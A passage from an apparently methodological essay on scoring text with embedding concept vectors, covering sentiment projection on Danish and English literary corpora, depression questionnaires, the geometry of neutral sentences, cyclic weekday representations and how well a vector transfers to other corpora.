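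The low plain cosines between the vectors from Noël's framings of evaluation awareness therefore don't show how differently those vectors would rank the same texts. Two vectors can give nearly identical rankings if they differ mainly in directions where the texts hardly vary. But even a small difference along a direction where they vary a lot can change the ranking completely.

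## From two labelled groups to a continuous score

Most of the experiments so far tested whether positive examples outscore negative ones. A scholar tracing the mood of a novel also needs the score to rank the novel's many mild sentences.

### Separating, ranking and measuring

A score can separate two groups perfectly and still fail to rank the sentences within them. Take six invented sentences with human ratings from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive):

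| Sentence | Human rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| They buried the boy on Tuesday. | 1 | −0.2 |
| The doctor said the cancer had spread. | 2 | −0.3 |
| The soup was horrible, truly horrible. | 3 | −0.4 |
| What a lovely, lovely teapot! | 7 | 0.4 |
| She passed her final exam. | 8 | 0.3 |
| He came home from the war alive. | 9 | 0.2 |

Every positive sentence scores higher than every negative one, so the AUROC is 1. Within each group the order is exactly backwards, as it might be if the vector mainly reflected emotional adjectives. The Spearman correlation over all six sentences is still 0.54, because it also reflects the gap between the groups.

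If a score puts several large groups in the right order but orders the sentences inside each group at random, the Spearman correlation is 1 − Σp³, where p is each group's share of the sentences. For two equal groups that is 0.75. A score can therefore get a high rank correlation on a test that uses only extreme sentences, even if it cannot rank sentences by degree.

Even when a score ranks sentences perfectly, equal steps in the score may not match equal steps in the concept. Suppose true sentiment runs from −1 to 1 and the score is its cube. The Spearman correlation is 1, but a rise in sentiment from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.125 to the score, while a rise from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.875. If the sentences are spread evenly over the range, this distortion lowers the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, only to 0.92.

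Unequal steps can distort average scores. A chapter whose three sentences have sentiments of 1, −0.6 and −0.6 has a slightly negative average sentiment, but its average cubed score is 0.19. It outscores a chapter of three neutral sentences, even though the cubed score ranks every sentence correctly. Sentiment arcs, which plot the smoothed mood of a story from beginning to end, rely on such averages. Human ratings can't fully settle whether the steps are equal, because a rater's step from 5 to 6 may not be the same size as a step from 8 to 9.

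### What the projection discards and where its zero lies

Projection splits an embedding into a part along the concept vector and a part at right angles to it, and keeps only the first:

e = (e·v̂)·v̂ + remainder

Two sentences that differ only in the remainder get the same score. The method is meant to do this when the sentences differ in topic. But "The food was superb and the waiter was vile" and "The restaurant opens at six" may also get the same score, so a middling score doesn't distinguish mixed feelings from none.

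A raw score of zero has no special meaning, and the scores of a whole collection can lie far to one side of it. Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, scored weekly posts by 177,829 users of Keep, a Chinese fitness app. They averaged the word vectors in each text and projected the average onto seven axes, each running between two sets of opposed words. They interpret zero as the neutral point, but on the axis from failure to success the mean score was 1.95, and the lowest was 1.07 after they had capped the most extreme 1% of values. If zero were neutral, these scores would mean that practically every user wrote about success every week. On the axis for difficult goals, the mean was −1.08. Deng and Li standardised the scores before using them in regressions, so the offset does not distort those results.

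Standardising the scores sets zero at the batch average, which needn't be neutral. It also preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, so if the scores are only good for ranking sentences, standardising can't make equal gaps in score correspond to equal differences in the concept.

The two class means provide a more stable scale. If m is the projection of the point halfway between them, then

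2(e·v̂ − m)/‖v‖

is −1 at the negative class mean and 1 at the positive one. A sentence keeps the same score in every batch. Zero is then halfway between the labelled extremes, although neutral sentences needn't lie exactly there.

### Dot product or cosine

When embeddings vary in length, the dot product and the cosine can rank sentences differently. With v̂ = (1, 0), an embedding at (2, 4) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 0.45, while one at (1.5, 0.5) has a dot product of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.95. The first embedding has the higher dot product because it lies further along v̂, but the lower cosine because it makes a larger angle with v̂.

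The dot product and cosine coincide when every embedding has length one. The Qwen3 embedding models, which *semanticfa* (2026) uses to compare questionnaire items, rescale every vector to that length. Subtracting the average embedding afterwards makes the lengths unequal again and can change the ranking by cosine, but not the ranking by dot product.

Deng and Li's method treats a word outside its vocabulary as a vector of zeros. If half the words in a text were outside the vocabulary, the text's average vector would be half as long. A typical success score would drop from 1.95 to 0.98 and a typical difficulty score would rise from −1.08 to −0.54, so the text would appear to express less success and more difficulty.

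Vector length may affect their scores even when no words are missing, since averages of a few word vectors tend to be longer than averages of many. Four of the axes represent sources of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed: past success, learning from others, encouragement, and physical and emotional state. On all four, the standard deviation is 31% or 32% of the mean, as we would expect if the text vectors all pointed the same way and differed only in length. Differences in length would also help explain why the four scores correlate at 0.79 to 0.96 with one another and at −0.60 to −0.68 with the difficulty score, whose mean is negative. A shared feature of the texts' content could produce the same pattern, and recomputing the scores as cosines would help distinguish the two explanations.

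### Sentiment in hymns, fairy tales, prose and poetry

The most direct evidence that a difference of means can rank sentences by degree comes from Lyngbaek and colleagues (2025). Their main corpus, Fiction4, contains 6,300 sentences or lines of verse from the Danish hymns, Andersen tales, Hemingway prose and Plath poems mentioned earlier. Two or three people rated each one from 1 to 9 for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is.

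They labelled sentences with an average rating of 7 or more as positive and those with 3 or less as negative. They computed the vector from 40% of these labelled sentences, 204 positive and 168 negative. The embeddings came from paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2, a fairly small model with 278 million parameters that averages its token vectors.

They compared the projection with two dictionary methods, VADER and Syuzhet, which add up the sentiment values of individual words and apply some rules. These methods scored English translations of the Danish texts. They also compared the projection with classifiers that label a sentence positive, neutral or negative, of which XLM-RoBERTa did best overall. The table gives Spearman correlations with the average human rating.

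| | Sentences | VADER | Syuzhet | XLM-RoBERTa | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Fiction4 | 6,300 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Hymns (1798–1873) | 2,026 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Fairy tales (1837–1847) | 772 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Prose (1952) | 1,923 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Poetry (1965) | 1,579 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The projection had the highest correlation in every genre except fairy tales, where a classifier developed for nineteenth-century Danish novels reached 0.72. On the Danish texts as a whole, that classifier reached 0.67 and the projection 0.68. On the English texts, the projection and XLM-RoBERTa tied at 0.60. Translating the Danish texts into English lowered the projection's correlation to 0.65.

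The English figure of 0.60 is lower than the separate figures for prose and poetry. This can happen if one author's sentences score too high or too low on the vector as a group. Such a shift would bias comparisons between Hemingway and Plath without changing the ranking within either author's sentences.

An overall correlation of 0.66 is good evidence that the score ranks sentences by degree, because few sentences are extreme. The 40% share implies about 930 positive and negative sentences in total, so roughly 85% of the corpus has ratings between 3 and 7. By the earlier formula, a score that sorted all the sentences into negative, neutral and positive but ordered them randomly within each group would have a correlation of only about 0.38. Tied human ratings would raise this figure somewhat, but probably not to 0.66.

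The correlations may include the 372 sentences used to build the vector, since the Danish and English sets together are as large as the whole corpus. This probably makes little difference, because when Lyngbaek and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2026 with slightly different labels, the correlation was 0.66 both with and without held-out sentences.

The comparison with the classifiers is less secure. Lyngbaek and colleagues used a classifier's confidence to convert its label into a number. A positive label with confidence 0.67 became 0.67, a negative one became −0.67, and every neutral label became 0. All sentences labelled neutral therefore tie, which limits how well the classifier can rank a corpus of mostly mild sentences. Subtracting the probability of "negative" from the probability of "positive" would have preserved differences among the neutral sentences and might have narrowed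 the gap.

The conversion is also part of the reason the classifiers' scores cluster at zero and at the two extremes. The most probable of three labels always has a probability of at least a third, so no score can fall between 0 and 0.33 or between -0.33 and 0. The projection scores form a smooth bell curve. Human ratings come close to that shape when each is averaged over ten people, but averages over two or three people have a spike at neutral.

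A smooth distribution of scores is useful for sentiment arcs, because smoothing a series of mostly zeros and extremes flattens real variation. But it isn't evidence that the score measures sentiment. Projecting onto a random direction would often give a bell curve too, since a projection adds up many small contributions.

Lyngbaek and colleagues also tested the Fiction4 vector on EmoBank, which has 8,870 English sentences from 1990 to 2008 with ten ratings each. The projection reached 0.67 overall, compared with 0.65 for XLM-RoBERTa and 0.46 for the better dictionary. It did better than XLM-RoBERTa on fiction (0.64 against 0.56), travel guides and, narrowly, newspapers, but worse on letters (0.62 against 0.68), blogs and essays. The researchers suggest that the vector may be somewhat specialised to how fiction conveys feeling, which is more through concrete description than emotional words.

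### Agreement between raters is not a ceiling

In Lyngbaek and colleagues' table, the projection falls short of the correlation between human raters in two genres, although they write that it meets or exceeds that correlation in every genre. The projection's correlation was 0.69 for hymns and 0.66 for fairy tales, against 0.73 and 0.68 for the raters. The shortfall for fairy tales is within sampling error, but the one for hymns probably isn't. The projection tied with the raters on prose and was clearly ahead on poetry, with 0.70 against 0.59.

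Exceeding the raters' agreement would be less of an achievement than it sounds, because the projection's scores are compared with an average of two or three people's ratings, in which some individual quirks have cancelled. The raters' agreement is measured between one person's ratings and another's, so the quirks of both remain.

A simple model gives a fairer comparison. Suppose each rating is a shared judgement plus an independent error, and two raters have a correlation of r. One further rater would then have a correlation with the average of k raters of

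r·√(k/(1 + (k − 1)r))

and a score that matched the shared judgement perfectly would reach

√(kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)).

| | Raters per sentence | Two raters with each other | A further rater with the average | Projection with the average | Perfect score with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hymns | 2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Fairy tales | 3 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Prose | 2 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
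| Poetry | 3 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

By this estimate, the projection does as well as an additional human rater only on poetry, and it could be considerably better everywhere, including on poetry. The formulas strictly apply only to Pearson correlations, so the second decimal place is unreliable.

On EmoBank the projection looks better. Agreement between individual raters is only 0.34, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If we use alpha in place of r, a further rater would correlate at about 0.53 with the average of ten, well below the projection's 0.67. A perfect score would reach about 0.91.

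A classifier can agree with raters more than they agree with each other, although many in machine learning believe that agreement between raters sets a ceiling on performance. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that this agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the idea with simulated raters who chose between two labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the item. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 of these noisy labels. On new items, the raters agreed with each other at an F1 score of 0.58 (F1 combines missed positives and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), while the model agreed with them at 0.67.

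The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, whereas each rater sometimes gave the less likely one. This advantage can disappear if the model lacks information that the raters use. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems, collected in an earlier review, that agreed with raters more than the raters agreed with one another.

There is some limit to how well a model can predict emotion labels, but a few ratings per text are a poor basis for estimating it. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined a dataset of emotion labels with an average of 3.4 raters per text. Estimates of the share of a classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical method. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors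 were unavoidable.

### Depression and worry in people's own words

Psychologists have begun to use the same projection to measure people instead of sentences. This requires a different kind of validation, because a text may express sadness accurately and still be a poor indicator of whether its writer is depressed.

*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) used 247 sets of answers from 145 mostly British participants, many of whom took part twice. Participants answered direct questions, such as whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks, by choosing words from a list or by writing words, phrases or a paragraph.

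For depression, Luongo and colleagues built one axis from opposed words such as "happy" and "sad", and others from questionnaire items such as "I felt happy" and "I felt depressed". They compared the projection scores with the participants' totals on established questionnaires. The table shows Pearson correlations with the CES-D, a 20-item depression scale. They adjusted all these correlations upwards to allow for measurement error in the questionnaire.

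| Answer | Axis from single words | Axis from CES-D items |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen from a list | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Own words | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Phrases | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Paragraph, embedded whole | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Paragraph, average of sentence scores | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Paragraph, most extreme sentence score | 0.39 | 0.74 |

An axis made from a different depression scale did nearly as well as the one made from CES-D items, with correlations of 0.82 for chosen words and 0.73 for averaged sentences. This reduces the concern that testing a CES-D axis against CES-D totals is circular. Correlations with the PHQ-9, another depression questionnaire, were slightly lower. For worry and anxiety, the highest correlations were 0.72 with the GAD-7 anxiety scale and 0.75 with the Penn State Worry Questionnaire.

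The single-word axis clearly failed on whole paragraphs, where its result of 0.13 was not significantly different from zero. Scores from alternate sentences of the same paragraph also agreed poorly, with an estimated reliability of 0.21. Single words and paragraphs are very different kinds of text, and the axes made from full sentences worked better.

Scoring each sentence separately recovered much of the loss. Because projection is linear, averaging the sentence scores gives exactly the same result as scoring the average sentence embedding. The improvement therefore comes from embedding each sentence on its own, which suggests that the single embedding of a whole paragraph had lost or obscured much of the relevant information.

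Luongo and colleagues found that VADER did about as well as projection on words and phrases. On paragraphs, projection did better by 0.22 to 0.28, but they chose the best of three axes and three ways of handling the text, while they ran VADER only on the raw paragraph. Some of projection's advantage may come from that selection.

They also report that the distribution of projection scores closely resembled that of the questionnaire totals. As with the bell curve for sentiment, we can learn little about individual scores from this, because shuffling the scores among the participants would not change the distribution.

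### Goals and self-belief in fitness posts

Deng and Li had three experts code posts for two of their seven concepts. The projection's Spearman correlation with the experts' coding was 0.895 for goal specificity (518 posts) and 0.850 for physical and emotional state (536 posts). Counting the same axis words in each post gave correlations of only 0.733 and 0.161, mainly because most posts contained none of them.

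These correlations are much higher than those for literary sentiment, but the task was easier because Deng and Li chose posts that contained a measurable goal or an identifiable description of the writer's state. The correlations don't show how the score ranks the many posts that contain neither. The same three experts had approved the words that defined the axes.

As a second test, Deng and Li used the scores to predict exercise in the following week. A score one standard deviation higher for commitment to a goal was associated with about 7% more exercise, or roughly one extra minute. Adding the score to the other information about the user left the share of explained variation at 0.336. With more than two million observations, even tiny associations are statistically significant, so the result only weakly supports the claim that the score measures commitment.

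The near-identical self-efficacy scores are a more serious problem. The encouragement score had almost no association with later exercise on its own, but it had the largest negative coefficient when the other three scores were in the same regression. Deng and Li suggest that people ask for encouragement when they are struggling. That may be true, but the coefficient depends on the small part of the encouragement score that the other three don't share.

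Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, likewise found narrow concepts harder to place than broad ones. Plisiecki projected directions for emotions and personality traits onto axes for valence, arousal (how intense a feeling is) and dominance (how much in control a person feels). The 27 emotions and the broad personality domains mostly landed where psychologists would expect. Results for narrower personality facets were less certain because they relied on very little questionnaire text.

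Similar wording can make separate psychological problems look related. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a depression questionnaire and a post-traumatic stress questionnaire that contain almost the same item about sleep. Someone who talks about sleep will score higher on both items, whether or not the two kinds of sleep problem occur together.

Taking the difference between two sets of items removes some of these effects. In *From prediction to measurement*, Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues explain that similarity to a questionnaire's items partly reflects the formal style in which psychologists write them. Subtracting the average of the items describing no depression from the average of those describing depression should cancel that style.

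Averaging labelled sentences may not remove associations that the model learned from its training text. If a model places texts that mention being a woman closer to statements of depression, the scores may still correlate well with a questionnaire, because depression is diagnosed more often in women. Plank and colleagues point out that the usual correlations with questionnaires and outcomes can't reveal this bias. Comparing the scores of texts that are identical except for the writer's stated gender would test for it directly.

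## Neutral sentences and the test of linearity

A difference of means is calculated from only the two extremes, so it gives a straight line between them regardless of where neutral sentences lie. Neutral sentences can therefore be used to test the linearity assumption. If sentiment varies along a straight line, the mean embedding of neutral sentences should lie on the line between the negative and positive means.

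### Three vectors from three class means

In 2026, Lyngbaek and colleagues ran this test on Fiction4, EmoBank and 2,895 Facebook status updates, three collections that people had rated for valence. They labelled a sentence positive if its rating was at least one standard deviation above the collection's average, negative if it was at least one below, and neutral otherwise. They then computed three vectors, from negative to positive, negative to neutral, and neutral to positive.

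If the three class means lay in order on one line, all three vectors would point the same way and the cosine between any two would be 1. In all three collections, the vector from negative to positive had a higher cosine with each half vector than the half vectors had with each other. Lyngbaek and colleagues consider this consistent with neutral texts lying close to the axis but not on it.

However, every triangle has this ordering, because the full vector is the sum of the two half vectors. It therefore points between them and makes a smaller angle with each than they make with each other. Only the sizes of the cosines indicate how far the neutral mean is from the axis.

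To isolate the part of the neutral mean that lies off the axis, they used these steps:

1. Take the vector from the negative mean to the neutral mean, v_nn = μ⁰ − μ⁻.
2. Compute how far it extends along the unit concept vector, k = v_nn·v̂.
3. Subtract that part. The remainder, v_nc = v_nn − k·v̂, is the neutral component, and it is at right angles to v̂.

Suppose the negative mean is at (−1, 0), the positive mean at (1, 0) and the neutral mean at (0.1, 0.6). The full vector is (2, 0), and the half vectors are (1.1, 0.6) and (0.9, −0.6). Their cosines with the full vector are about 0.88 and 0.83, and their cosine with each other is about 0.46, an angle of 62 degrees. k is 1.1, and the neutral component is (0, 0.6).

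The three class means score −1, 0.1 and 1, so the neutral mean still scores near the middle. If the neutral mean were at (0.1, 6), it would still score 0.1, but the half vectors would point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.95. The cosines between the vectors can therefore be low even when the neutral mean scores near the middle. For scoring, the important number is k as a share of the full vector's length, which is 55% here.

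### Is the bend real?

Lyngbaek and colleagues plotted the Fiction4 sentences with the concept vector as one axis and the neutral component as the other. They describe the result as a continuous, banana-shaped curve. The way the axes are constructed guarantees part of this shape. The neutral component is at right angles to the concept vector, so the positive and negative means have the same value on it, and the neutral mean always has a higher one. If the neutral sentences were replaced with weather reports that scored in the middle of the concept vector, the plot would also show an arch.

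Sampling error can also produce a bend. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the extreme class means are 0.3 apart and each class has a total spread of 0.9, and that the true neutral mean is exactly halfway between them. If two thirds of the sentences are neutral, the cosine between the half vectors would be about 0.95 in a collection the size of Fiction4 and 0.89 in one the size of the Facebook set. Cosines from collections of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

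An experimenter can also run a split-half check here by computing the neutral component separately from each half of the sentences. If the dot product of the two results is clearly above zero, that indicates a real offset. Its square root estimates the length of the offset, which the experimenter can compare with the length of the concept vector. The published plot doesn't allow this comparison, because Lyngbaek and colleagues standardised both axes.

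Three class means also can't distinguish a curve from a separate cluster of neutral sentences. Sorting the sentences into ten rating levels would help, because on a continuous curve the mean value on the neutral component would gradually rise towards the middle levels and then gradually fall.

### Which curves keep sentences in order

Let s be a sentence's true sentiment, from −1 to 1, and let γ(s) be the mean embedding of sentences with that sentiment. Their average score is γ(s)·v̂. The averages are in the right order if they always rise with s, which means the curve γ never turns back along the concept vector. Movement perpendicular to the vector doesn't affect the scores.

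The table gives the average score for four curves. The negative half of each curve mirrors the positive half, and the concept vector runs between the two ends.

| Curve | s = 0 | s = 1/3 | s = 2/3 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow arch, (s, 0.6(1 − s²)) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Half a circle | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Three quarters of a circle | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Line that doubles back in the middle, 1.5s³ − 0.5s | 0 | −0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

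The arch does not distort the scores. The half circle keeps them in order but bunches them together at each extreme. On three quarters of a circle, the most positive sentences score no higher than mildly positive ones. On the line that doubles back, mildly positive sentences score below neutral ones.

The neutral mean falls exactly in the middle in all four cases, so a middle score for neutral sentences doesn't guarantee the right order. The Spearman correlation of 0.66 on Fiction4 is better evidence for sentiment. Most sentences in that dataset are mild, so a curve that badly scrambled the middle of the scale would make that correlation hard to reach.

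A bend can put sentences in the wrong order if the two groups of examples aren't equally extreme. If the arch is five times as tall, and the negative examples have s = −1 but the positive ones only s = 0.5, the concept vector tilts towards the top of the arch. Neutral sentences then score 2.50, while the most positive ones score 0.55. With the original shallow arch, the same imbalance leaves the order intact. Cutoffs set one standard deviation either side of the average can create this kind of imbalance in a collection of mostly cheerful sentences, where a "negative" sentence may be only slightly negative.

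Lyngbaek and colleagues raise the possibility that imperfect linearity causes some of the method's errors. One test is to predict the ratings from the projection score alone, then add the neutral-component score and the product of the two scores. The product is necessary because, on an arch, a high neutral component lowers the expected rating on the positive side and raises it on the negative side. If the added terms don't improve predictions for new sentences, the bend causes little of the method's error.

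### What the off-axis part could be

The paper's results section treats the neutral component as spurious information, while its conclusion suggests that neutrality has semantic content beyond the absence of valence.

The second description has some support in psychology. *Does Neutral Affect Exist?* reviews studies in which people rated how neutral they felt as well as how good or bad. In five samples, statistical analysis found a neutral factor in addition to the positive and negative ones, and some people reported feeling neutral and strongly negative at once. But these are reports of feelings, and a sentence such as "The form has four pages" can be neutral without describing a neutral feeling.

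Neutral texts may simply differ in topic or style, which would leave a systematic difference in the means however many sentences there are. Rønningstad, Storset and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Feelings*, report average lengths for Norwegian sentences in four classes:

| | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviews, tokens | 18.6 | 18.2 | 13.8 | 25.9 |
| Patients' comments, tokens | 12.5 | 17.0 | 10.8 | 22.3 |

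In the reviews, positive and negative sentences have almost the same length, so length would nearly cancel in the concept vector. Neutral sentences are about a quarter shorter, so length would remain in the neutral component. Neutral sentences can also differ from the others in topic. *HUME* (2025) describes a sentiment dataset in which many texts come from company and government press releases, such as one on pension savings in Kazakhstan. In Fiction4, the neutral component could partly represent an author if, for example, Hemingway wrote a larger share of the neutral sentences than of the extreme ones.

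Arousal is another candidate, because very pleasant and very unpleasant things tend to be more exciting than neutral ones. *Decoding the essence of two-character Chinese words* found this U-shaped relation in word ratings. A statistical model explained 55% of the variation in arousal without the square of valence and 61% with it. Lyngbaek and colleagues also found that arousal in EmoBank rises with distance from average valence, both in human ratings and in projection scores.

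Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar bend in language models and attributed it to arousal. They asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to classify the emotion in Reddit comments, then trained classifiers on the hidden states to tell each pair of emotions apart. They mapped 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, using the classifiers' accuracy as the distance between emotions. Positive and negative emotions formed the two arms of a V, with neutral near the point. They found the same layout in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

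They also tested how well different maps kept neighbouring emotions together. With one dimension, a method that follows the curve outperformed a straight-line method by 0.155 for Gemma and 0.099 for Mistral, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two or more dimensions, the difference was always below 0.03. The curve therefore matters most when the emotions are reduced to one dimension, as in a projection score. Still, they judge the overall nonlinearity to be modest.

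Finally, the neutral class may combine sentences that express no feeling with sentences in which good and bad balance. A single scale from negative to positive can't separate the two, as *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* explains. *DynaSent* (2020) shows how serious this can be by having five people relabel each of 229 sentences labelled neutral in a widely used set of film reviews, with "mixed" as an option.

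| New majority label | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 64 | 28% |
| Negative | 57 | 25% |
| No sentiment | 44 | 19% |
| Mixed | 39 | 17% |
| No majority | 25 | 11% |

Fewer than a fifth of the "neutral" sentences lacked sentiment. The neutral class in Fiction4 may be just as varied, since it covers every rating within one standard deviation of the average. It could also include sentences on which the raters disagreed, because a low rating and a high rating average to the middle. Mixing would move the neutral mean off the axis only if the balanced sentences also had something in common, such as greater length or words like "but".

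### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Neutrality has content of its own | The neutral component survives matching for topic, author, length and arousal |
| Topic or style | It shrinks when all three classes have the same mix of topics, authors and lengths |
| Low arousal | It shrinks among sentences with equal arousal ratings |
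| Mixed labels | Sentences without feeling and balanced sentences have different means, and the component changes with their proportions |

Some of these tests need no new data. EmoBank and the Facebook set already include arousal ratings, and the Fiction4 analysis could be repeated separately for each author. Comparing the neutral components of different collections would also help, if the cosines are corrected for split-half agreement.

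A stricter test would use triplets of sentences about the same event, such as "The letter came and she wept", "The letter came and she sang" and "The letter came and she filed it". Topic and most of the style would then cancel. Topic and style probably account for some of the neutral component, given the differences in sentence length, but how much of it would remain in such triplets is an open question.

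If the neutral component reflects a lack of feeling, it could separate neutral sentences from mixed ones. *Beyond the bipolar* recommends separate positive and negative scales for surveys, and the half vectors are an equivalent. In the worked example, suppose a sentence with strong mixed feelings is at (0, −0.6). The ordinary projection gives it 0, close to the neutral mean's 0.1. But measured from the neutral mean, it scores 0.58 towards positive and 0.66 towards negative, while the neutral mean scores zero on both. If the three class means lay on one line, the two half scores would be exact opposites, so the second would add no information.

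### Concepts with no single opposite

Sentiment has two opposite ends, but many concepts, such as language, are sets of alternatives with no opposites. If the class means for French, German and Japanese are equally far apart, a vector from the French mean to the German mean gives the Japanese mean a score exactly halfway between the other two, as if Japanese were a mixture of French and German. Subtracting the average of all the other languages from the German mean gives a vector with a usable score for German, but this vector depends on which other languages are in the collection.

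Placing k categories at equal distances from each other takes k − 1 dimensions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found that mutually exclusive categories form polytopes in language models. A polytope generalizes shapes such as the triangle and the pyramid to any number of dimensions.

A single projection tracks only part of how emotions vary. Hollowell plotted the 171 emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B on the two directions along which they vary most. Outraged, nervous, depressed and sullen all lie on the unpleasant side, but outraged and nervous are high in arousal while depressed and sullen are low. A valence score would put outraged and depressed close together. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the first principal component of a set of emotion vectors correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while arousal was spread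 over several later components. The valence ratings came from the model itself, so that correlation shows consistency within the model more than agreement with people.

### Cyclic concepts

The days of the week have an order but no ends. Put them at equal steps around a circle and take the vector from Monday to Thursday. The scores are:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
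| −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.78 |

Along this direction, Saturday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. No other direction would fix this, because a line can't keep all seven days in order and also put Sunday next to Monday. Two perpendicular directions are enough, because together they give each day's angle around the circle.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found such circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to compute, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another. It reported that the circle represents time continuously, so a point between Monday and Tuesday would have a meaning.

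Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute that last claim in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They fitted a smooth ring through the seven weekday means in Llama 3.1 8B and looked for anything that fell between the days. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the ring, but clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

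Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. Their hidden states mostly stayed lined up with one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the ring. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. They note that weekdays are already discrete, so the result may not carry over to a concept such as colour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) did find that models' answers about colour and temperature change smoothly as a push follows the fitted curve.

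The dispute is relevant to the sentiment banana because a smooth curve through class means doesn't show that the points between them correspond to intermediate amounts of the concept. For sentiment, human ratings of mild sentences provide evidence that they do.

Gupta and colleagues also examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. Hidden states for the same day had a scatter of 0.65 of the ring's radius, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. When they replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius. A raw score for a weekday would therefore partly measure the preceding text, and taking the difference between two versions of the same text would remove that effect.

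### Quantities spread over several directions

A model can represent a quantity along a curve even when the quantity has two clear ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text to predict when to start a new one. The model represents the count along a rippled curve in a few dimensions. On a short straight line, 41 and 42 characters would be almost indistinguishable, but the curve separates neighbouring counts without needing a new dimension for each. A difference of means between short and long lines of text would cut across the ripples, so projecting onto it could put some intermediate counts in the wrong order.

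The best direction can also change along the scale. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how models represent their estimate of a distribution's mean. It finds that the direction separating neighbouring values rotates as the mean increases, so a readout needs at least two dimensions. A single vector might distinguish low values well but high values poorly.

Such results contradict the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that for some features the amount rises steadily along a direction over a useful range. An experimenter can measure whether a given concept is one of them.

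With labels for several levels or categories, the experimenter can compute the mean embedding of each and the share of the variance among these means that lies along the concept vector. In the worked example with the neutral mean at (0.1, 0.6), the share is 89%. For evenly spaced weekdays it is 50% in any direction in the plane of the circle, and for 20 equally distant emotions it is about 5%. Sampling error lowers the share, so each level needs plenty of examples. The experimenter also has to check the order of the average scores, because the share is 100% for the line that doubles back in the middle, even though mildly positive sentences score below neutral ones there.

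## Using a vector on other corpora, languages and concepts

A concept vector is portable if it ranks sentences correctly in texts unlike those its examples came from. Without a portable vector, a historian with ten thousand unrated letters would first have to rate several hundred by hand.

### What a change of corpus can reveal

Any property that is more common in one group of examples contributes to the vector. This improves the ranking of new sentences only if the property also accompanies the concept in those sentences. The table shows this for the vector v + 0.6u from the earlier example, in which exclamation marks were more common among the positive sentences.

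| Exclamation marks in the new corpus | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 70% of positives, 40% of negatives (as in the source) | 0.88 |
| 50% of each | 0.75 |
| 40% of positives, 70% of negatives | 0.58 |
| 20% of positives, 80% of negatives | 0.36 |

Testing on a new corpus can therefore reveal a leak that testing on held-out sentences from the source corpus would miss. But a second corpus with the same punctuation pattern also gives 0.88, so good transfer doesn't rule out a leak that both corpora share.

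A leak can also go unnoticed because the property doesn't vary in the new corpus. Suppose Danish is more common among Fiction4's positive sentences because so many of them come from hymns. The Fiction4 vector would then point partly towards Danish. In an all-English corpus, this would shift every score by about the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The leak would only distort the ranking in a collection that mixed the two languages.

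A vector can score low on new text without having a leak, because the new sentences may be harder to score by any method or their ratings may be less reliable. The fair comparison is with a vector built from the new corpus and tested on the same sentences.

### Sentiment vectors from literature, EmoBank and Facebook

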